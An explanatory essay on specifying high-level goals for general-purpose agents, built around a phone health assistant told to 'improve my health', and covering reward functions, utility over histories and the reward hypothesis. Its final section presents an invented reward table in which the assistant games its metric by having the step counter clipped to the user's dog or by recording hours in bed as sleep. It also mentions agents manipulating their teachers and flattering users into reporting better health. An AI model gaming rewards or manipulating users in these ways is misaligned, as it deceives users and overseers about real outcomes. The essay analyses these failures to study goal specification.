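# Specifying High-Level Goals for a General-Purpose Agent in the Real World

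## What a general agent is given when it is given a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A general-purpose agent can do this in many kinds of surroundings and for many goals, including ones its designers never considered. Specifying a goal for such an agent means stating what it should bring about, in a form it can use to choose between actions. People usually state their goals as outcomes in the world, such as a cured disease or a longer life. But the agent has access only to a stream of input, and most problems of goal specification start from that difference.

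Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, took up the problem early because many of them define intelligence partly in terms of goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) starts from a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent with that ability won't necessarily have good goals, because almost any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, as Everitt and colleagues put it, so a designer who wants the agent to have a particular goal has to give it that goal.

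The example used throughout is a health assistant that runs on a phone and has been told by its user to "improve my health". It receives readings from a wristband (heart rate, steps, movement during the night) and any messages the user types, and it can send messages back. Similar products are on sale. For example, Google has replaced its Fitbit app with Google Health, which includes an AI Health Coach (Bhatia, 2026, *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*).

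### The loop of action and observation

The usual mathematical description of the agent's situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses for agents that must handle many tasks in many places. Time runs in steps. At step t the world is in some state sₜ, which covers everything that bears on what happens next. The agent receives an observation oₜ, takes an action aₜ, and the world moves on:

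sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ)

The first line gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The second gives the probability of each observation, given the state. For the health assistant, the state includes the condition of the user's arteries, a virus caught on Tuesday, a quarrel at work and how tightly the band fits. The observation is a few numbers from the band and perhaps a line of text.

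The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy is a rule that takes the history and the task and returns an action. In Zhu's version, the agent is given the task but has to infer from its history alone what sort of environment it is in. That history is often too long to use all at once. For example, the raw data from a wearable device soon exceeds what a language model can take in at one time, so the agent in *HiMe* (2026), a health platform that people run on their own hardware, has to decide what to analyse.

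A reward is a number that the agent receives or computes at each step and tries to accumulate. Zhu writes it as r(sₜ, aₜ), a function of the state and the action, and the agent's objective is the policy with the highest expected total. A utility function is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, which may be histories or states of the world. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives every history h a utility u(h) between 0 and 1 and works out the value of a history by looking ahead:

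v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability, by the agent's lights, of observing o next if it does a after h, and w is a weight, usually smaller for times further off. So the value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best available continuation, averaged over what the agent might observe. The agent takes the action that leads to that best continuation. (AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal of a general agent, has this form.)

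These formulas are each incomplete for the health assistant. The reward r(sₜ, aₜ) takes the state as input, which the assistant never has. Zhu assumes for simplicity that the reward function already exists, and adds in a footnote that designing one is an engineering problem in its own right. For a goal like the user's, designing it is most of the work. The utility u(h) takes an input the assistant has, but the designer must specify which histories are those of a person getting healthier.

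### World models and latent variables

To act well, the agent needs some model of the hidden state behind its observations. Zhu admits that "world model" is a loose term, covering everything from video predictors to learned simulators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines it in the sense useful for goal specification, as an internal model of the hidden state, how that state produces observations, and how actions change it. A latent variable is a quantity in such a model that the agent infers from observations rather than observing directly.

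Inference of this kind has two steps. The agent first predicts the present state from its earlier beliefs and its last action, then corrects the prediction in the light of the new observation, by Bayes' rule:

p(sₜ | hₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Suppose the assistant predicts a 5% chance that the user has an infection today. Overnight, the user's resting heart rate runs high. If this happens on 80% of nights with an infection and 10% of nights without one, the chance of infection rises to about 30%. In the morning the user types that their throat hurts, which 60% of infected users and 5% of the others would report. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the chance is now about 83%, so the assistant has a fairly firm belief about something that none of its sensors can detect.

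The example is somewhat artificial because a person wrote "infection" into the model beforehand. A model that the agent learns for itself need not contain any such item. Zhu assumes no one-to-one match between the learned representation and the true state. A learned model could forecast tomorrow's heart rate very well without containing any single quantity that a doctor would recognise as health.

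Some agents learn to act directly, with no world model in their design, and one might hope to avoid the whole question by building those. For sufficiently capable agents this probably fails. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue any sequence of up to n sub-goals, each of the form "reach one of these states", with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that anyone who can query such an agent can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone. The trick is to offer the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Which way it goes reveals which is likelier to succeed, and enough of these choices pin down the probability P of a given transition to within

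√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101, so longer plans require a better model. The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes all of it, and that the agent never randomises. Cifuentes (2026) removed the last two assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

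So a designer can expect a general agent to contain some sort of world model, even if nobody built one in, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to attach a goal to that model. But the queries in the original proof are written in terms of states the experimenter has already listed. The theorem shows how to recover the way those states lead to one another, but it does not help a designer who cannot say which states are healthy.

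### Narrow tasks and high-level goals

In chess, a designer can write down the goal before the first game, and it will be correct in every game afterwards. The positions are all of a known kind, and the rules fix what each move does and define a win as a position where the opponent's king is under attack and no legal move saves it. Much early AI research dealt with problems of the same type. The standard example is the blocks world, where the goal "A on B, and B on C" is either true or false of an arrangement of blocks, and the program is given the arrangement.

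"Improve my health" is a high-level goal because it describes a broad outcome, with no fixed list of situations, moves or success tests. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) similarly distinguish goals that reach well beyond the current task from "mission-awareness", their term for goal-directed behaviour on one specific task or a set of related tasks. An agent with the wider kind of goal has to weigh conflicting sub-goals. For example, an assistant with the health goal will soon have to choose between the user's training and sleep when both need the same hour.

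Real requests of the two kinds can be very similar. For a prototype health agent, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,370 questions that people had put to Google's search engine, chatbot and fitness services. Their paper, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, contrasts a user who asks how many hours they slept on average last month with one who asks how to improve their sleep quality. The first question can be answered by arithmetic on the data. A third user asks what time to go to bed to improve their sleep score. This sounds like the second request but is much nearer the first, because a device computes the score from its own readings. A designer who treats a request for better sleep as a request for a higher score has turned a high-level goal into a narrow one, and has also changed what the user asked for.

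Improvement also has no end point. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) denies that general improvement is a goal in the strict sense, since it defines no end and no definite achievement. This is partly a dispute over the word "goal", but it matters in practice. A chess program can check for mate and stop, whereas the health assistant needs a standard of comparison, and the instruction doesn't specify when the user should be healthier than, or over what period. A running programme that lowers the user's resting heart rate this spring and wrecks a knee next year could be an improvement or a failure, depending on the standard used.

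The instruction also leaves out everything else the user values. In *'The coach suggested I ditch my dog'*, Blake (2026) reported on users of Fitbit's AI coach who found its fitness advice unhinged, and the title quotes one of them. Whatever happened in that case, an instruction like "get me fitter" does not specify that the user wants to keep their dog.

### How much the designer knows beforehand

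A utility function is part of the agent's definition, so it has to exist from the first time step, before the agent has learned anything. The utility function a designer can write therefore depends on how much they already know about the environment. Hibbard distinguishes three cases: complete knowledge, partial knowledge and no knowledge.

Zhu uses chess as an example of complete knowledge. The designer programs the model in advance and defines the goal over it. The designer can still do this when some information is hidden. In poker, the agent can't see the other players' cards, but the designer knows what cards there are and can easily define "holds the best hand". The agent then has to estimate a hidden state with known dynamics, which engineers call filtering and Zhu treats as a standard problem. The health assistant's problem is harder because nobody has a full list of what might be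 hidden.

At the other extreme, the designer knows nothing about the environment. The assistant's input might be unlabelled columns of numbers, with no assurance that any of them comes from a heart or that a person is involved at all. Hibbard argues that every way of specifying a goal then fails. The designer cannot define a goal on the agent's world model, because they cannot describe anything it will contain. They could define a goal on observations, but would have no reason to prefer one function of the numbers to another. In reinforcement learning, the designer defines no outcome and the agent learns to collect a reward that arrives from outside. Hibbard replies that anyone who knows the reward is an accurate guide to what the agent should do already knows something substantial about the environment.

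The reply seems right. Any rule that scores histories must give the same score to two worlds that send the assistant exactly the same readings, messages and rewards, even if the user recovers in one and gets worse in the other. The rule is good only if the designer knows enough about the environment to dismiss the second world. This also applies to a reward channel, since someone has to confirm that it is reliable.

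The physical world falls between the extremes. The designer of the health assistant knows that there are people, that they have bodies which can be well or ill, and that a wristband usually sits on a wrist. The designer does not know this user, their undiagnosed conditions or their habits, and there is a good deal about health that medicine has not found out. Hibbard's sample goal for this case is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write and it means nothing to the agent until the agent has learned a model in which something answers to "John Smith" and something to "healthy". The search may turn up no match, or more than one. (Hibbard's own proposal is to define utility on the learned model and let the agent look for the match.)

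Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, show what a robot can already do with partial knowledge. They put a four-legged robot in places it had no map of and gave it instructions such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content". The robot did not know where the barrels were or what would mark one as hazardous. In that example it ruled out one candidate on inspection, pulled tarpaulins off two more, and read the signs underneath. In the formal version of the task, the robot earns +1 for reporting an answer when the world is in a goal state and −1 for reporting one when it is not. It is not told which states are goal states, so it has to infer them from the instruction and from what it finds. Over 15 tasks, its success rate was within 7 percentage points of an oracle policy's and more than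 four times that of a language-model planner without feedback from the environment.

Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the information needed to complete the task is visible once the robot looks in the right place, possibly after moving something out of the way. For the barrel, this means there is a sign under some tarpaulin. The health assistant has nowhere to look that would reveal the user's health in the same way, and even a full medical examination would only give it more observations.

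### The gap, and the decisions it forces

In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton uses "experience" to mean the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world, and calls it "the agent's only access to the world". But people care about the world itself. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of someone who wants an apricot on a plate. The agent gets a camera image, and a reward when a human observer sees the apricot and presses a button. As long as the button is pressed only when there is a real apricot on the plate, a goal about the button and a goal about the apricot coincide, but they are still different goals, and nothing guarantees that they will coincide once the agent can do more.

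In the health assistant example, the user's reported health could diverge from their actual health without anyone intending it. The assistant's messages affect the user's body slowly, through what the user does, but they immediately affect what the user types back. A user who is told every evening that they are doing splendidly may well report feeling better.

Sutton and Arbital start from nearly the same premise and draw opposite lessons from it. Sutton favours stating goals in terms of experience, as reward, because that is what an agent can learn from. For Arbital the target has to be the thing in the environment that lies behind the experience. Somebody who sits down to write the goal has to take a position on this first, and further decisions follow, roughly in this order:

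1. What is the goal a function of: the agent's observations, its whole history, or the contents of its world model?
2. What is it made from? The designer can use signals that the world already provides, such as measurements, or build in a few drives and let the agent derive more specific goals from them.
3. What stops the agent from meeting the goal by altering its own inputs?
4. How does the goal attach to the user's health itself, when the agent only ever meets health's usual appearances?
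5. What becomes of the goal when the agent revises its picture of the world and the old categories disappear?
6. Should the designer write the goal at all? The agent could learn it from people's behaviour and judgements, or take it as an ordinary sentence and interpret that.
7. How can anyone check which goal the finished agent has?

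## Choosing what the goal is a function of

The only information the health assistant is certain to have is its own history of readings, messages and replies, so a designer might begin by writing the goal as a function of that history. There are at least four ways to do this, which differ in how much of the history someone has to remember and in which goals they can express.

### Four forms of goal

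The most common form of goal is a sum of rewards. For example, the assistant might receive a reward of 1 for each night the user's resting heart rate stays below 60, and try to maximize the total. A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action, so computing it doesn't require the earlier history. But *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) observes that in the real world, the most recent observation leaves out much that is relevant. A heart rate of 50 is a good sign in a user who has been training for months, but may be a bad sign in one who started a new heart drug on Monday.

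The goal could instead be a yes-or-no condition on the observations, such as "below 60 on every night in June". The assistant then tries to make the condition as likely as possible to hold. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) mentions several systems that state tasks this way, as logical formulas that are true or false of a whole run. However, this treats all failures as equal. If a robot's task is to reach a certain square in a grid, walking into a fire counts the same as never leaving the starting place. Similarly, after one bad night on 2 June, nothing the assistant did for the rest of the month could change whether it met the goal.

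A utility function over whole histories avoids this, because it can give any history any number. It covers both of the forms above, and there is also a way back from utilities to rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that a designer can pay the agent, for each step t after a history h, the amount by which that step changes the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

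Over a whole history, these rewards add up to u, apart from a constant. So the main difference between rewards and utilities is memory, because each of these rewards depends on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) uses an even more general form, taken from Bowling and colleagues. A goal is a preference over probability distributions of experience, where A ⪰ B means that the agent likes distribution A at least as much as distribution B. Any policy in a given environment produces such a distribution, so the goal also ranks policies.

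This lets a designer care about risk. Suppose that luck gives the user a gain of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the assistant can then add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, the total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it adds 1 only when the user was unlucky, the total is always 1, with a variance of zero. A designer who scores policies by, say, the average minus three times the variance will prefer the second policy. A single history has no variance, so this score is not the expected value of any utility function over histories.

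Amir and colleagues also used the idea to infer goals from behaviour. In the experiment they analysed, rats sniffed an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. Each candidate goal scored a rat's history by a weighted sum of three differences: large against small amounts, short against long delays, and right against left pokes. The best-fitting weights for amount and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated rats choosing at random, but the weight for side was not. The result is sensible, but it depended on someone listing the three features beforehand.

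### Leaving the task to the environment

AIXI, the ideal agent that the previous section mentioned, maximises a sum of rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing the action aₖ at step k in a single line, which is easier to read as two:

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ

ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q such that U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

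In the second line, each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. A universal computer U runs q on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI keeps only the programs that reproduce everything it has received so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(q), so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. In the first line, the square bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's lifetime, at step m. The alternating maxima and sums are the same look-ahead as in Hibbard's formula, carried through to step m.

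AIXI's rule does not specify a task. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper by Hutter that introduced the theory, explains that except in special cases, the designer knows neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. Hutter therefore has the environment supply the reward as part of the agent's input. The programs that remain under consideration must predict rewards as well as observations, so AIXI learns its task the same way it learns everything else. The same agent could play chess, with a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each game, or look after somebody's health, with no change to its definition. Achieving a fixed goal is the special case in which the agent receives a single reward when it succeeds.

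This works as a theory of intelligence, but somebody with a goal in mind still has to decide what determines the reward. For a robot with an AIXI brain, Hutter suggests some combination of the robot's battery level, the condition of its body and the rewards and punishments of its teachers. He also lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the behaviours to consider. For the health assistant, a person or a program would have to judge how well the user is doing, which was the original problem.

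Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) doesn't leave the goals out. Goertzel defines the "pragmatic general intelligence" of an agent π roughly as follows:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g), over all environments μ and goals g

Here ν(μ) is the probability of the environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V measures how well the agent achieves g there. A second version also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses. "Lower the blood pressure" would have a high weight in an environment with a hypertensive patient and zero weight on a chess server. On this definition, an agent's intelligence depends on how well it achieves the goals that matter in the environments where it will probably be, which seems closer than AIXI to what a designer of real products needs. The definition requires the designer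 to decide which goals count but doesn't provide a way to write them down.

The designer could keep AIXI's way of learning but replace the incoming reward with a utility function over what the agent perceives. If that utility had no upper limit, as with a health assistant that counts days with healthy readings, the agent would have no basis for preferring one policy to another. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined if the agent gives some probability to every computable environment and its utility can demonstrably exceed any bound. The probability of an environment falls as its program gets longer, but fairly short programs can produce utilities that grow faster than any computable function, so the expected utility sum contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. The simplest remedy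 is to bound the utility, as Hibbard does by keeping it between 0 and 1.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If it is right, a designer loses nothing by using only rewards.

This is true in a trivial sense. If the goal is for the agent to behave in one particular way, the designer can give a reward of +1 for the right action in each state and −1 for any other, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out. But a designer who already knew the right action in every state would not need an agent that can work out how to cure a disease.

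Bowling and colleagues give the hypothesis a more useful meaning by asking when a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can reproduce a given preference over distributions of histories. It can if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility.

1. Completeness: for any distributions A and B, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
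2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some weighted coin toss between A and C is exactly as good as B.
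5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four guarantee a utility function whose expected value gives the right ranking. The fifth allows the agent to build up that utility one step at a time:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

So the hypothesis is true of exactly those goals that meet the five conditions, and the dispute is then about whether people's goals meet them.

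Completeness is open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must exclude goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. The health assistant's user might have no view on how many months of life their dog's company is worth. The assistant still has to do something, and whatever it does will favour one side, but it could also ask the user. A reward function that has already fixed the trade-off gives it no reason to ask.

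Assuming that preferences are transitive seems safe for one clear-headed person but less safe when several people set the goal, because majorities among them can prefer walking to swimming, swimming to cycling, and cycling to walking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows why no reward function fits preferences like these. The differences in reward around any such loop must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

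Independence fails for a type of goal that designers often want, which is to maximise one thing while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the assistant should maximise fitness, provided that the chance of injury is at most 5%. A gentle plan offers a gain of 1 with a 4% chance of injury, and a hard plan offers a gain of 3 with an 8% chance. Only the gentle plan is within the limit, so it is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the user follows the plan or rests, which brings no gain and no risk. The gentle plan now offers an average gain of 0.5 with a 2% chance of injury, and the hard plan offers 1.5 with a 4% chance. Both are within the limit, so the hard plan is better. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure and conclude that constrained goals do not always fit their account of what a goal is.

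The designer could replace the limit with a penalty that subtracts a set amount of fitness for each injury. This restores independence and is probably right for a sprained ankle. It is harder to accept for vital functions, since no amount of hydration makes up for a lack of oxygen. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that bodily drives work as minimum requirements rather than as quantities to maximise, because physiological variables have lethal limits.

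### A task that no Markov reward expresses

The fifth axiom concerns memory, and Abel and colleagues show that even a simple task can violate it. In one of their examples, a robot in a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. They prove that no Markov reward on the robot's position makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

A smaller version of the problem shows why. Suppose the assistant sends one message every morning and one every evening, each recommending either a walk or a rest. The user should have exactly one walk a day, at either time. The acceptable policies are walk–rest and rest–walk, and the unacceptable ones are walk–walk and rest–rest. A Markov reward can assign a separate value to each of four recommendations: a morning walk, a morning rest, an evening walk and an evening rest. Together, the two acceptable policies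 include each of these once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore have the same combined value as the unacceptable ones, whatever values are assigned, so they can't both be better than both unacceptable ones.

In terms of the axiom, an evening rest is better than an evening walk if the morning was spent walking, but worse if it was spent resting. The earlier step reverses the preference, which γ(t) cannot do because it can only shrink a preference.

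The standard reply is to put the missing fact into the state. If the evening observation includes what the user did in the morning, a Markov reward function can easily reward exactly one walk, and Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that does this in general. This works well for any single task, but the designer has to know which facts about the past will matter, and for a goal like health that list may be very long.

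Another result from Abel and colleagues has had less attention but is more troubling for a general-purpose agent. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them. When the environment is known, their algorithms can efficiently find a suitable reward for a task or report that none exists. But a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will end up in may be unable to write one reward for the task, even if a suitable reward exists for that environment.

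### Outcomes that real numbers cannot rank

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real-valued rewards must misrepresent some goals, because those goals lack the Archimedean property of the real numbers. This property means that if you keep adding the same positive amount, however small, you eventually pass any given number.

A hypothetical robot surgeon can make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means a difference of at least 1, and death scores −1,000, then each mistake scores at least 1 lower than the last, and after about a thousand mistakes, one will score as badly as a death. A larger penalty for death only makes this happen later in the series.

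Replacing an infinite reward with a very large finite one can lead an agent to the wrong choice, as Alexander shows with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing on other presses. An agent with these rewards would keep pressing blue forever. If the designer replaces infinity with 1,000,000, then after press 2²⁰ the next blue reward is 1,048,576 presses away, and the agent will do better with red. The designer could make the substitute grow with the waiting time, but Alexander replies that this just writes the correct answer into the reward, which is possible only when the designer already understands the environment completely.

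This is mathematically correct, but it relies heavily on the requirement that the gaps never shrink. Alexander notes that if they do shrink, real numbers can keep everything in the correct order. For example, the mistakes could score −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, with death at −1. He objects that the later mistakes then become almost indistinguishable. A more serious problem is that a surgeon with these scores would accept a risk of death of almost 7/8 to avoid the third mistake. The designer can reduce the acceptable risk to just under one in a million by scoring death at −1,000,000, and can set any other positive limit, however small, in the same way. But real numbers can't express a refusal to accept any risk of death, whatever the benefit.

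This is again a matter of the continuity axiom, and hardly anybody has a goal that rules out ever risking a particular outcome. A surgeon with such a goal could never give an anaesthetic. So for medicine, the best reply to Alexander is that we don't want the robot to have the goal he describes. This reply doesn't cover his purely mathematical examples, such as rewarding an agent for the logical strength of the theories it writes down. The trap still applies to those examples, but it limits what a reward can represent and doesn't show that an agent trained on ordinary rewards would be unable to attempt the task.

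For those who do want such goals, Alexander suggests either telling the agent which outcomes are better than others, without using numbers, or using a number system that contains infinities. He considers the surreal numbers the most promising such system but hesitates to call them practical.

### What a history that stops is worth

A designer who replaces rewards with a utility function over histories has to decide what a history is worth if it stops, a choice that rewards had concealed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that this choice arises when AIXI is extended to general utility functions.

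The question arises because some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses print a few observations and then never print another. No algorithm can filter out all such programs, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The standard interpretation is that the missing probability is the probability that the agent dies. Under this interpretation, the designer must assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one.

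Wyeth and Hutter's example has two actions. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a chance of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the payment. Rewards at step t have a weight of 2⁻ᵗ. A cautious policy that always takes action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

A risky policy that always takes action 2 receives the payment at step t only if it has survived t times, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵗ. It is therefore worth

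2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

So the cautious policy is better. But this assumes that a history which stops earns nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for treating the missing probability as death, and they think it equally natural to treat it as ignorance: the hypothesis has stopped making predictions, and anything might happen next. They consider an agent that responds to such ignorance by assuming the worst. In this environment every reward is 1 or 2, so the worst that can happen after a stop is a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy is then sure of at least 1 in total, plus an extra 1 for each step it survives, weighted as before:

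1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3

Now the risky policy is better, even though the environment and the payments are the same and the agent is pessimistic in both cases. If the designer had included 0 in the list of possible rewards, the worst case would have been 0 and the value would have gone back to 2/3, even though this environment never pays 0. It is rather alarming that whether the agent acts cautiously or recklessly can depend on a detail that a programmer might settle with little thought.

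The health assistant's readings might stop because the user has died or because the band is in a drawer. If the rule gives every history in which readings stop the same low value, the assistant will have too strong an incentive to keep the band on the user's wrist. If the rule instead assumes that later readings would be tolerable, the assistant will have too little incentive to prevent the user's death.

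A general utility may also have no best policy. Suppose the agent can act once, and earns 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t, with no discount for delay. Waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that kept choosing the better option would never act. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility to be continuous, which means, roughly, that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to it. A designer who wants the user to be healthy "eventually" has to add a deadline or a discount for delay.

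### Which form to use

Markov rewards have the best tools. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that much of their popularity comes from how well they suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and not from what they can express. A yes-or-no condition is the easiest form to check afterwards, and it suits prohibitions, such as never recommending more than the maximum dose of a drug. Utilities over histories are the natural choice when the order or duration of events matters, if the designer bounds them and deals with endings. Preferences over distributions can express limits on risk that the other forms cannot, but the designer must compare whole ranges of possible outcomes, which people find difficult. For the health assistant, I expect most designers to choose a Markov reward with a few facts about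 the past added to the state, and to put the prohibitions in separately.

Whichever form the designers choose, the goal is still about experience. Bowling and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem in which the preference concerns the designer's observations instead of the agent's. This helps if the designer can see more than the agent, but nobody observes a person's health directly. An agent that could rewrite its own observations (the problem of the delusion box) could meet a goal in any of these forms without helping anyone. De Blanc, whose proof assumes a utility over perceptions, calls that assumption perhaps the most questionable in the paper. It is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves.

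## Building a reward from signals the world provides

People still propose goals defined on perceptions, despite De Blanc's doubt about them, because measurements are what an agent can learn from. But the designer must decide which measurements count, because none is labelled good or bad. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests that the user state a broad goal in ordinary words and that a learned function turn the measurements into a reward. David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind at the time, and Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis.

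### Judging before and after the consequences

The usual alternative is what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. An expert judges whether the assistant's advice is good, or picks the best of several answers, and the verdict becomes the reward before anyone sees how the advice affects the person who follows it. The objection is that the agent can't discover any strategy that its judges underrate. If the judges believe that people with back pain should stay in bed, an assistant that recommends walking will score badly, even if walking would help.

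A grounded reward comes from measured consequences. An educational assistant could get its reward from the student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could get it from the tensile strength that a simulator calculates. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting what happened to them. Silver and Sutton's examples include people saying whether a cake was tasty, how tired they were after exercising, or how much their head hurts. They expect such reports to produce better recipes and treatments than an expert's judgment of the proposal beforehand.

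Sutton expressed the same preference on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describing the method that scales as trying things and seeing what works: "No one has to tell you." This is persuasive about the means to a goal, but when the goal is another person's health, somebody has to say what counts as working.

Slow outcomes also blur the distinction. The assistant can't wait thirty years to see what happens to the user's arteries, so it has to learn from something it can measure this month, such as resting heart rate. Whoever chooses that signal is still judging in advance, but they are judging whether a lower resting heart rate means better health rather than whether each piece of advice is good. That's still an improvement, because the medical evidence about heart rates is better than a rater's evidence about one message to one user.

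### From a broad goal to a number

There is no shortage of signals. Silver and Sutton list about two dozen, including profit, exam results, hunger, energy consumption and "likes". A designer could build a separate agent for each one, and they mention an argument that even a single signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because pursuing a simple goal in a complex environment takes many skills. But an agent devoted to one fixed signal is of little use to somebody who wants something else, so they sketch a reward that adapts to the user:

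1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. For fitness, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results.
3. The agent learns to get as much of this reward as it can, by trial and error or by planning with a world model.
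4. The user gives feedback from time to time, such as how satisfied they are, and the feedback adjusts the network so that it selects or combines the signals differently.
5. The agent carries on learning with the adjusted reward.

Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below. They give no formula, but one way to write it is

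lower level: π_w = the policy π that maximises E[ Σₜ r_w(hₜ) ]

upper level: choose w to maximise E[ F | π_w ]

Here w stands for the network's adjustable settings, r_w(hₜ) is the reward it gives for the history so far, and F is the user's feedback. The lower level learns from thousands of measurements a day, while the upper level learns from occasional remarks by the user. If the scheme works, a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning that needs no human.

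A footnote in the paper gives another reading, in which the user's feedback F is the agent's only real reward and the agent builds the lower-level reward r_w for itself as a means of getting F. The agent then has a reason to do anything that raises the user's reported satisfaction. On the first reading, the agent's reward is r_w, and F is used only to adjust w.

*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post about the paper, argues that the paper never explains which observations should become rewards, how their meaning should change with context, or which signal should take priority when two conflict. The criticism is fair, although Silver and Sutton present the idea only as a sketch. Answering those questions is most of the work of writing the health assistant's goal, as a numerical example helps show.

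### An invented fitness reward

Suppose the network has settled on the following reward for each day. The formula and all the numbers are invented.

reward = 0.4 × (hours of sleep / 8) + 0.4 × (steps / 10,000) + 0.2 × (60 / resting pulse)

A user who sleeps for 8 hours, takes 10,000 steps and has a resting pulse of 60 scores exactly 1. A wristband measures sleep and pulse, and a counter clipped to the user's clothing measures steps. The assistant can only send messages, but it can try different ones and see how the score changes. One day it suggests clipping the counter to the dog's collar, which would count the dog's steps as the user's.

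| What happens | Sleep (hours) | Recorded steps | Resting pulse | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 7.5 | 9,000 | 62 | 0.93 |
| Counter on the dog | 7.5 | 20,000 | 64 | 1.36 |
| Counter on the dog, steps capped at 10,000 | 7.5 | 20,000 | 64 | 0.96 |
| Sixteen hours in bed, recorded as sleep | 16 | 0 | 70 | 0.97 |

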